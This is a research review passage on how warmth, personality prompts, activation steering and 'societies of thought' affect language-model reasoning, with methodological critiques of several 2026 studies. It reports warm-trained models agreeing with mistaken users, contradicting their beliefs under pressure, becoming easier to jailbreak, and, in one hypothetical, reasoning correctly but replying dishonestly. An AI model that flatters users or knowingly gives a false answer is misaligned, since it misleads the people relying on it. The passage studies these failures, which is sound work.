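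A system prompt asking for warmth also increased errors in some cases, though less consistently. When the user stated a false belief, the increase reached 14 points in the Qwen model and 12 in the larger Llama model. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so forgetting during training can't explain these increases.

But the cold models weren't a neutral comparison. The rewriting instructions specified efficient, information-focused answers, and training on these might improve accuracy and offset some of the harm from fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. They did not include a model trained on the original replies, with no change of tone.

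### Is warmth the cause, or the training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters. The data had three versions, one with the original replies, one with warm replies, and one with replies in a tone suited to the topic.

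Training on the original replies also lowered accuracy. Averaging the scores for TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the three tests closest to those in the earlier study, gives:

| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63.3% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

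The warm versions of Llama and Qwen did slightly worse than the versions trained on the original replies, but the warm DeepSeek model did better. Averaged over the three models, warmth made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the long casual conversations in the training data and the mostly single factual questions in the tests.

The effect on mathematics was even larger. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model fell from 82 to 55 percent after training on the original replies and to 59 percent after training on the warm ones. This model had been trained to write long chains of reasoning, which ordinary chat replies don't contain. It may have stopped writing them, much as Qwen3-8B stopped backtracking after training on short chemistry traces. Shi and colleagues didn't count reasoning steps, so we can't confirm this. But the result shows how a researcher who changed a model's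 personality with chat data could damage its reasoning and wrongly blame the personality.

This is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all of the errors in the smaller models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. It doesn't explain their results for larger models, because cold training on the same conversations did little or no harm to those with at least 32 billion parameters. Larger models may be less easily disturbed by fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also trained for warmth on nearly ten times as many conversations, which could cause more forgetting.

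The studies also measured different things. Ibrahim and colleagues found the biggest effects when users were sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues did test emotional messages, but on models trained with a different dataset. Their sycophancy test could not have shown much harm, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94 to 96 percent of the time before training.

The original replies aren't a perfect control either. Rewriting the other replies may have improved them in ways unrelated to warmth, which would hide some of the harm caused by warmth. To settle the disagreement, researchers could have one language model rewrite the same replies in warm, cold and neutral styles, train small and large models on each version, and include conversations with users who are sad or wrong.

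### Knowing the answer and saying it

Shi and colleagues' second training experiment may be better evidence about reasoning than their first, because they built a dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a consistently warm tone and another in a tone that depended on the task, such as direct for mathematics and firm when a user was wrong.

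This time, warm training did much less harm to most scores. The exception was MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes when asked without pressure. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | Llama, before | Llama, warm | Qwen, before | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 | 38 | 83 | 79 | 82 | 82 |
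| TriviaQA | 66 | 66 | 54 | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 | 74 | 82 | 80 | 73 | 73 |
| MedQA | 59 | 59 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 66 |
| MASK | 50 | 27 | 31 | 22 | 68 | 55 |

The warm Llama model still solved the same share of mathematics problems and recalled the same share of facts, but it was much less likely to stick to its beliefs under pressure. This result makes the paper's conclusion that warmth isn't the root cause of unreliability seem too strong. The models trained with a varied tone scored 42, 51 and 62 percent on MASK, better than the warm models in all three cases.

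This dataset had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the varied answers, which trained the models to be firm with mistaken users. MASK has only 125 questions, and its scores moved unpredictably. Training on the original chat replies had raised Qwen's score from 31 to 63 percent but lowered DeepSeek's from 68 to 42 percent.

Still, the pattern fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that their warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K but were more likely to agree with a mistaken user. Both results suggest that warmth affects what a model says more than its ability to work out the answer. If so, accuracy on questions from sad or mistaken users is a poor measure of reasoning.

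A thinking model would allow a more direct test, because researchers could read its reasoning as well as its reply. Suppose a user writes that 17 × 6 is 112. If a warm model works out 102 in its reasoning but still agrees with the user, it has reasoned correctly and given a dishonest reply. If it agrees without doing the calculation, its warmth has changed how it reasons.

### Can a model be warm without becoming less reliable?

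If warmth and agreement go together only because of the training examples, better examples should separate them. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried this with safety in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that refusals stayed about the same.

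Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. They report that training on these conversations reduced jailbreaks across four models. The rewritten conversations contain examples of being kind to someone without giving in. The original ones may have few such examples, since most people have little reason to argue with a chatbot that is helping them.

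Shi and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to make a model warmer. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewarding empathy made the model more empathetic but weakened its factual recall and honesty about its beliefs. One run isn't much evidence, but it suggests that the trade-off doesn't depend entirely on chat data. A reward that also counted correct answers might avoid it.

Prompting is the easiest way to make a model warmer, and its effects on reasoning are hard to predict. When Shi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to be increasingly warm, its GSM8K score fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 percent. But a prompt asking Llama-3.1-8B for warmth throughout raised its score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent.

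Kindness probably didn't make Llama better at arithmetic. The comparison prompt told it to give direct answers, while the warm prompt was longer and more detailed, which the researchers suggest encouraged it to work through the problem. Asking base models to show their working had a similar effect. The same warm prompt halved Llama's accuracy on a medical reasoning test, from 43.4 to 21.7 percent. A personality prompt can change how much a model writes and which question it answers, so researchers need to control for both before attributing the result to personality.

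### Predicting the side effects of a personality

Developers would find it useful to know in advance which personalities will help or harm a model's performance on a given task. Anthropic's persona vectors can help predict how training data will change a model's traits, but predicting how those changes will affect its reasoning is a different problem.

The researchers who steered the Big Five tried a simple method called Dynamic Persona Routing. For each new question, it finds the most similar question in a set that the model has already answered under every personality. It then recommends all the personalities that got the earlier question right. The researchers compared the results for Llama-3-8B with those of the best single setting:

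| Benchmark | Routing | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 78.7% | 54.1% |
| GPQA | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.1% | 36.7% |
| IFEval | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| BigBenchHard | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K | 67.2% | 72.2% |

The comparison favours routing, because a recommendation counts as correct if any of the recommended personalities solves the problem. If the method recommended three personalities at random, and each had an independent 50 percent chance of being right, at least one would be right 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). A user would still have to pick one of the three answers. A fair test would recommend a single personality, or compare the method with the same number of personalities chosen at random.

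Even with this advantage, routing did worse on GSM8K and BigBenchHard. On those benchmarks and on MuSR, the score in the last column is also the model's score without steering. So for mathematics and difficult logic problems, none of the personalities the researchers tried improved on Llama's default.

### Has the trait changed, or is the model damaged?

Changing a model's activations enough can make it reason badly without giving it a recognisable personality. In an experiment from May 2026, researchers moved a model's activations one way along a direction linked to reward, and the model doubted correct arithmetic until its writing became incoherent. This is closer to a change of mood than of personality, because it affects how well the model seems to expect things to go rather than how it consistently treats people. It is also an extreme example of extra doubt that doesn't improve a model's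 answers.

Testing a personality change at several strengths would help to distinguish the trait's effect on reasoning from damage to the model. For example, a little extra anxiety might make a model check its work more and catch more mistakes, while a lot might make it incoherent. Testing only at full strength would show just the incoherence.

Researchers could also look at which answers change. General damage to the model should cause many kinds of errors, including broken formatting, repetition and failures on easy questions. A trait should have a more specific effect. For example, an impulsive model should lose the most accuracy on problems where the obvious answer is wrong, and little on other problems. If a random change of the same size caused the same errors, there would be no reason to attribute them to impulsiveness.

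## Does reasoning itself use several voices or characters?

The experiments on warmth and the Big Five gave a whole model one personality and tested whether it reasoned worse. But a thinking model might use several personalities within a single answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that thinking models reason well partly because their traces work like a debate between characters with different traits and expertise. If so, personality is part of reasoning, and making a model less sceptical or less anxious might remove some of its checks. The paper gives fairly good evidence that a conversational way of writing is associated with better answers, but much weaker evidence that characters are responsible.

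### Finding voices in a reasoning trace

Kim and colleagues collected answers to 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction-following from six models. Two were thinking models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were ordinary instruction-trained models asked to write out their reasoning before answering. Two of those, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, come from the same base models as R1 and QwQ, which allows a fairly close comparison between thinking and ordinary models.

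A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace: asking a question and answering it, switching perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer questions and 21.3 points more likely to switch perspective. The differences between QwQ and its ordinary counterpart were larger, at 45.9 and 37.8 points. All four ordinary models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, rarely showed these behaviours, so size doesn't explain the difference.

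The judge then counted the separate voices in each trace, answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise and marked which text belonged to it. In R1's trace for an organic chemistry problem, the judge found five voices. One was a "Critical Verifier" with the lowest possible score for agreeableness (1 out of 5) and the highest for conscientiousness. Another, which struggled to picture a molecule, got the highest score for neuroticism. The judge found only one voice in V3's trace, which ended in a wrong guess. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the paper's charts that the thinking models averaged 2.9 voices per trace and the ordinary models 1.4.

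To measure how varied the voices were, Kim and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each trait within a trace. These are the differences between the thinking models and their ordinary counterparts, adjusted for the number of voices:

| Trait | R1 minus V3 | QwQ minus Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Openness | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 0.25 |
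| Conscientiousness | −0.29 | −0.40 |

The thinking models' voices varied more in every personality trait except conscientiousness. The researchers compare this to human teams, which some studies have found do better when members vary in extraversion and neuroticism but worse when they vary in conscientiousness.

### What counts as a new voice?

The judge's instructions make these results hard to interpret. They list "wait", "but" and "actually" as signs of a new perspective, along with any move from calculating to checking or correcting. The judge must also treat every identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives.

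Under these instructions, the judge could reasonably find a calculator and a critic in an invented trace such as "4 × 6 is 24. Wait, I need 22. Let me subtract instead." The questionnaire includes the item "tends to find fault with others", so the critic would probably score low on agreeableness. If it had also written "Hmm, I'm not sure", it might have scored higher on neuroticism. One backtrack would then have produced two characters with different personalities. Thinking models backtrack more than ordinary ones, so we would expect this method to find more voices, and more varied ones, in their traces even if no characters were involved. Backtracking could also explain the finding that R1's traces became more conversational on harder problems, where there is more to correct.

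Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It matched 82 percent of the text to the right speaker in debates between two people and 69 percent in debates between four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show whether the judge would find only one in a transcript of someone thinking aloud and changing their mind. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* also points out that the researchers checked the personality scores less rigorously than the other measures.

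### Steering a feature for surprise

The steering experiment is more informative because it measures whether answers are correct as well as the judge's opinions. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on layer 15 of the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each feature, they collected about 50 passages of ordinary text that activated it and had a language model decide how many were conversations. They then looked for features that were active mostly in conversations and mostly near the start of a sentence.

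From these they chose feature 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise or realisation. About 66 percent of the passages in which it was active were conversational, which put it in the top 1 percent of features. It was active on only 0.016 percent of tokens, so it seems to represent something quite specific.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without steering, the model solved 27.1 percent of 1,024 puzzles. Adding the feature's direction at a strength of 10 raised accuracy to 54.8 percent, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Accuracy was lower when the direction was added or subtracted at a strength of 15, which the researchers attribute to excessive steering.

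A published example suggests how steering might have helped. The model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote one paragraph, used numbers it hadn't been given and got the wrong answer. With steering, it began "Okay, so I have this problem" and tried one combination after another, often writing "wait" between attempts, until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

Distilled R1 models typically produce long traces like the second one, so the unsteered paragraph is unusual. The prompt may have pushed the model out of its usual way of reasoning, and the vector may have brought it back. The researchers adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviours, but they don't describe doing so for accuracy. A simple control would be to start the unsteered model's answer with "Okay, so" and see how much of the improvement appears. Sinii and colleagues got most of one vector's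 effect by starting the answer with the single word "To".

Kim and colleagues controlled for the possibility that steering with any feature would help by comparing 300 random conversational features with 300 random non-conversational ones. They tested each feature on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by 4.17 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.8.

This difference is probably real, but the two groups differed in more than conversation. The researchers required the conversational features to be active near the start of a sentence and didn't require this of the others. Such features can influence what the whole sentence does, such as whether it continues a calculation or questions it. A fairer comparison would use non-conversational features that are also active near the start of a sentence. The difference is also small next to the 27.7 points gained with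 feature 30939, so most of that gain must come from something more specific than conversation in general.

### How much of the gain comes from checking?

Steering with feature 30939 made all four conversational behaviours and the reasoning behaviours more common. On average, each trace contained 5.8 more verifications, 0.9 more backtracks, 0.6 more subgoals and 0.8 more instances of working backwards from the target. Subtracting the feature's direction made all of them less common.

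To estimate how much of the improvement came through these reasoning behaviours, the researchers used mediation analysis. This method splits the total effect of steering into a part that passes through intermediate steps and a part that is left over:

$$\text{total effect} = c' + \sum_i a_i b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the change in behaviour $i$ caused by steering, $b_i$ is the change in accuracy associated with one more instance of that behaviour, and $c'$ is the remaining change in accuracy, called the direct effect. Suppose steering adds 6 checks per answer and raises accuracy by 28 points, and each extra check is associated with one extra point. Checking would then account for 6 of the 28 points, and the other 22 would be the direct effect.

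Kim and colleagues estimated an indirect effect of 0.066 through the reasoning behaviours and a direct effect of 0.228, so the behaviours accounted for about 22 percent of the total (0.066/0.294). The paper names verification, subgoals and working backwards as the behaviours responsible, but not backtracking, even though steering increased it.

The other 78 percent includes everything that the four counts miss, such as longer answers or a return to the model's usual way of reasoning, so it doesn't measure the direct contribution of conversation. The 22 percent isn't clearly causal either, because the researchers changed the feature and not the checks themselves. In this puzzle, verification means comparing a result with the target, as in "25 is not equal to 22", so nearly every failed attempt can count as verification. The analysis may mostly show that a model that tries more combinations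 is more likely to find the right one.

The researchers also used this method to explain why R1 and QwQ are more accurate than ordinary models. They report a total advantage of 0.26. Of this, 0.07 came through social behaviours, 0.01 through social behaviours that led to reasoning behaviours, about zero through reasoning behaviours alone, and 0.06 directly. By the paper's definition, these parts should add up to the total, but their sum is only 0.14. It is also strange that checking and backtracking contributed almost nothing by themselves, since the steering experiment suggests that reasoning behaviours help.

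As further evidence of characters, Kim and colleagues report that steering activated about 316 more personality-related features per trace, after adjusting for length. But they defined these features broadly. A language model classified the dictionary's features from short descriptions, labelling 5,455 as personality-related and 15,436 as expertise-related. One feature that became more active was "informal expressions of confusion or frustration", which we'd expect in any trace full of "hmm" and "wait".

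### Training on dialogues and monologues

Conversational behaviours also appeared in training that did not directly reward them. Kim and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with reinforcement learning, giving 90 percent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 percent for the right format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. The model asked and answered more questions and wrote more conflicts between perspectives. It switched perspective more often until about step 160 and less often after that, while how often it reconciled perspectives hardly changed.

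At step 120, the judge found two voices in one trace, one that did the calculations and one that assessed their progress. The researchers take the use of "we" as a sign that the two recognised each other as a group, but most mathematics textbooks also use phrases like "we need to find". They also describe one voice as high in extraversion, although neither scored above 2 out of 5 on that trait in the published example.

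Next, they tested whether learning from conversations helps a model learn to reason. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote dialogues in which two, three or four characters solved Countdown puzzles together. Each dialogue began by describing the characters, such as an extroverted mathematician and an analytical engineer. The researchers kept 600 dialogues with correct answers and generated monologues that solved the same puzzles. They trained one copy of a small base model on the dialogues and another on the monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. These are the approximate accuracies:

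| Model | Step of reinforcement learning | Trained on dialogues | Trained on monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two Qwen models ended up with almost the same accuracy, so in Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up learning. The advantage in Llama was larger and lasted longer.

The published examples suggest that the dialogues and monologues differed in more than format, although *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* treats this comparison as perhaps that paper's strongest evidence, on the grounds that only the format differed. In the dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32, and one writes "Wait, let me recalculate". The monologue goes straight to the solution and then verifies it. If the other examples are similar, only the dialogues showed the model how to recover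 from a failed attempt. This could explain the dialogues' advantage without any contribution from the characters, and would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the structure of reasoning traces matters most.

In another experiment, models trained on Countdown dialogues learned to identify false political claims faster. The researchers compared them only with models that had no such training, so training on monologues might have helped as much.

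### Following eight roles through an answer

Herrmann and colleagues looked for several voices in the activations instead of the text. The eight reasoning roles in their "polylogue" study come from a 1985 theory of how people solve mathematical problems: Interpreter, Analyst, Planner, Solver, Explorer, Verifier, Monitor and Arbiter. The last of these commits to an answer. They measured the projection of the activation $a_t$ at each token onto each role's vector $v_k$:

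$$s_{k,t} = \frac{\langle v_k, a_t\rangle}{\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

This gives eight curves over the course of an answer. In the four models tested, the Interpreter was strongest at the start and the Arbiter at the end, much as we would expect from any solution that starts with the question and ends with the answer.

The eight vectors overlapped considerably. Their effective rank was only 1.9 to 3.7, so most of the variation among them lay along two to four directions. The Solver and Verifier vectors were especially close to each other.

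The researchers then compared the curves with the text. They had Llama-3.3-70B label each paragraph with one role and checked how highly the activations ranked that role. In two of the four models, the ranking from the activations did worse than a fixed ranking that always put the most common label first. Some of this mismatch may come from giving each paragraph a single label, since a model can explore an idea and check it in the same paragraph.

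The curves helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but so did curves made from eight random directions. Herrmann and colleagues therefore say that the predictive signal can't be attributed to the meaning of the roles. Without this control, the result would have looked like evidence that the roles were real parts of the reasoning.

In the distilled Qwen model, the best predictor of a wrong answer was a high Monitor score at the last token. Perhaps a model that is still tracking its progress at the end hasn't solved the problem. The result may also come from the researchers' limit of 3,072 tokens per sequence, which many reasoning traces exceed. If the limit cut a trace off, its last token would fall in the middle of the reasoning, and the model would be marked wrong because it never answered.

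For each model, they then turned the five most predictive features into a steering plan, such as adding the Interpreter vector in the first paragraph and the Arbiter vector near the end. They tested the plans on 504 exam questions:

| Model | Layer steered | Unsteered | Steered | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 63.3% | 64.1% | +4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 62.3% | 64.5% | +11 |
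| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 44.4% | 48.8% | +22 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 53.0% | 38.5% | −73 |

Three models improved, but with 504 questions each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the two smaller gains could easily be chance. The researchers didn't steer with random vectors for comparison, and they had chosen the layers and strengths using a mostly different set of characters. The largest gain came from steering Nemotron at what appears to be its last layer, so the vectors may mainly have made certain words more likely, as Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector did. Some of the improvement could also come from more answers finishing within the token limit, since in one example steering towards the Arbiter made the model stop reasoning once it had an answer.

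Phi-4-reasoning lost far more than any other model gained. The vectors may have acted at the wrong moments or disrupted the text, but Herrmann and colleagues haven't yet examined the outputs to check. Either way, the study gives little support to the idea that separate roles inside a model take turns at reasoning. The researchers use "polylogue" only as a name for the curves and don't claim that the model contains separate agents.

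### Characters, manner or the judge?

The voices have three main explanations. The model may represent characters with different traits, whose disagreements improve the answer. It may have learned a conversational style in which phrases like "wait" and "oh" tend to come before it checks its work. Or the judge may be labeling ordinary changes of direction in the reasoning as different characters.

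The judge's instructions can explain much of the difference between R1 and V3, but not why steering with one feature doubled accuracy. A conversational manner explains that result well, and also fits Vitenko's finding that blocking the words that open doubtful paragraphs lowers a model's score. The first explanation isn't needed to account for any of the experiments, but they don't rule it out. On current evidence, the most likely explanation is that a conversational manner triggers checking and further attempts, and that the judge adds most of the personality.

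A more careful version of the training experiment could separate the effects of the reasoning steps, the number of speakers and their personalities. Researchers would start with solutions that include failed attempts and checks, then write each one in three ways, keeping the steps and their order the same and the length about equal. One version would have a single voice, another several speakers with the same personality, and the third several speakers with different personalities. They would train a copy of the same model on each version, then give every copy the same reinforcement learning.

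If the model trained on different personalities did best, that would be good evidence that the characters matter. If both kinds of dialogue worked equally well and beat the single voice, the benefit would come from the conversational format. If all three did equally well, the benefit would come from the reasoning steps alone. The researchers could also show the judge the single-voice solutions. If it found several characters in those too, its counts for R1 and QwQ would mostly reflect changes of direction in the reasoning.

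That experiment would show what helps a model learn, but an existing thinking model might work differently. Researchers could test one by holding its activations steady along the directions for agreeableness and neuroticism while it reasons, so that no part of the trace could be much more critical or anxious than another. They would then count its checks and score its answers, and repeat the test with random directions. If the voices became more alike while the checks and accuracy stayed the same, the reasoning wouldn't depend on the differences in personality. If the model stopped catching its mistakes, and random directions didn't have that effect, a developer couldn't remove the critical voice without losing some of the reasoning.
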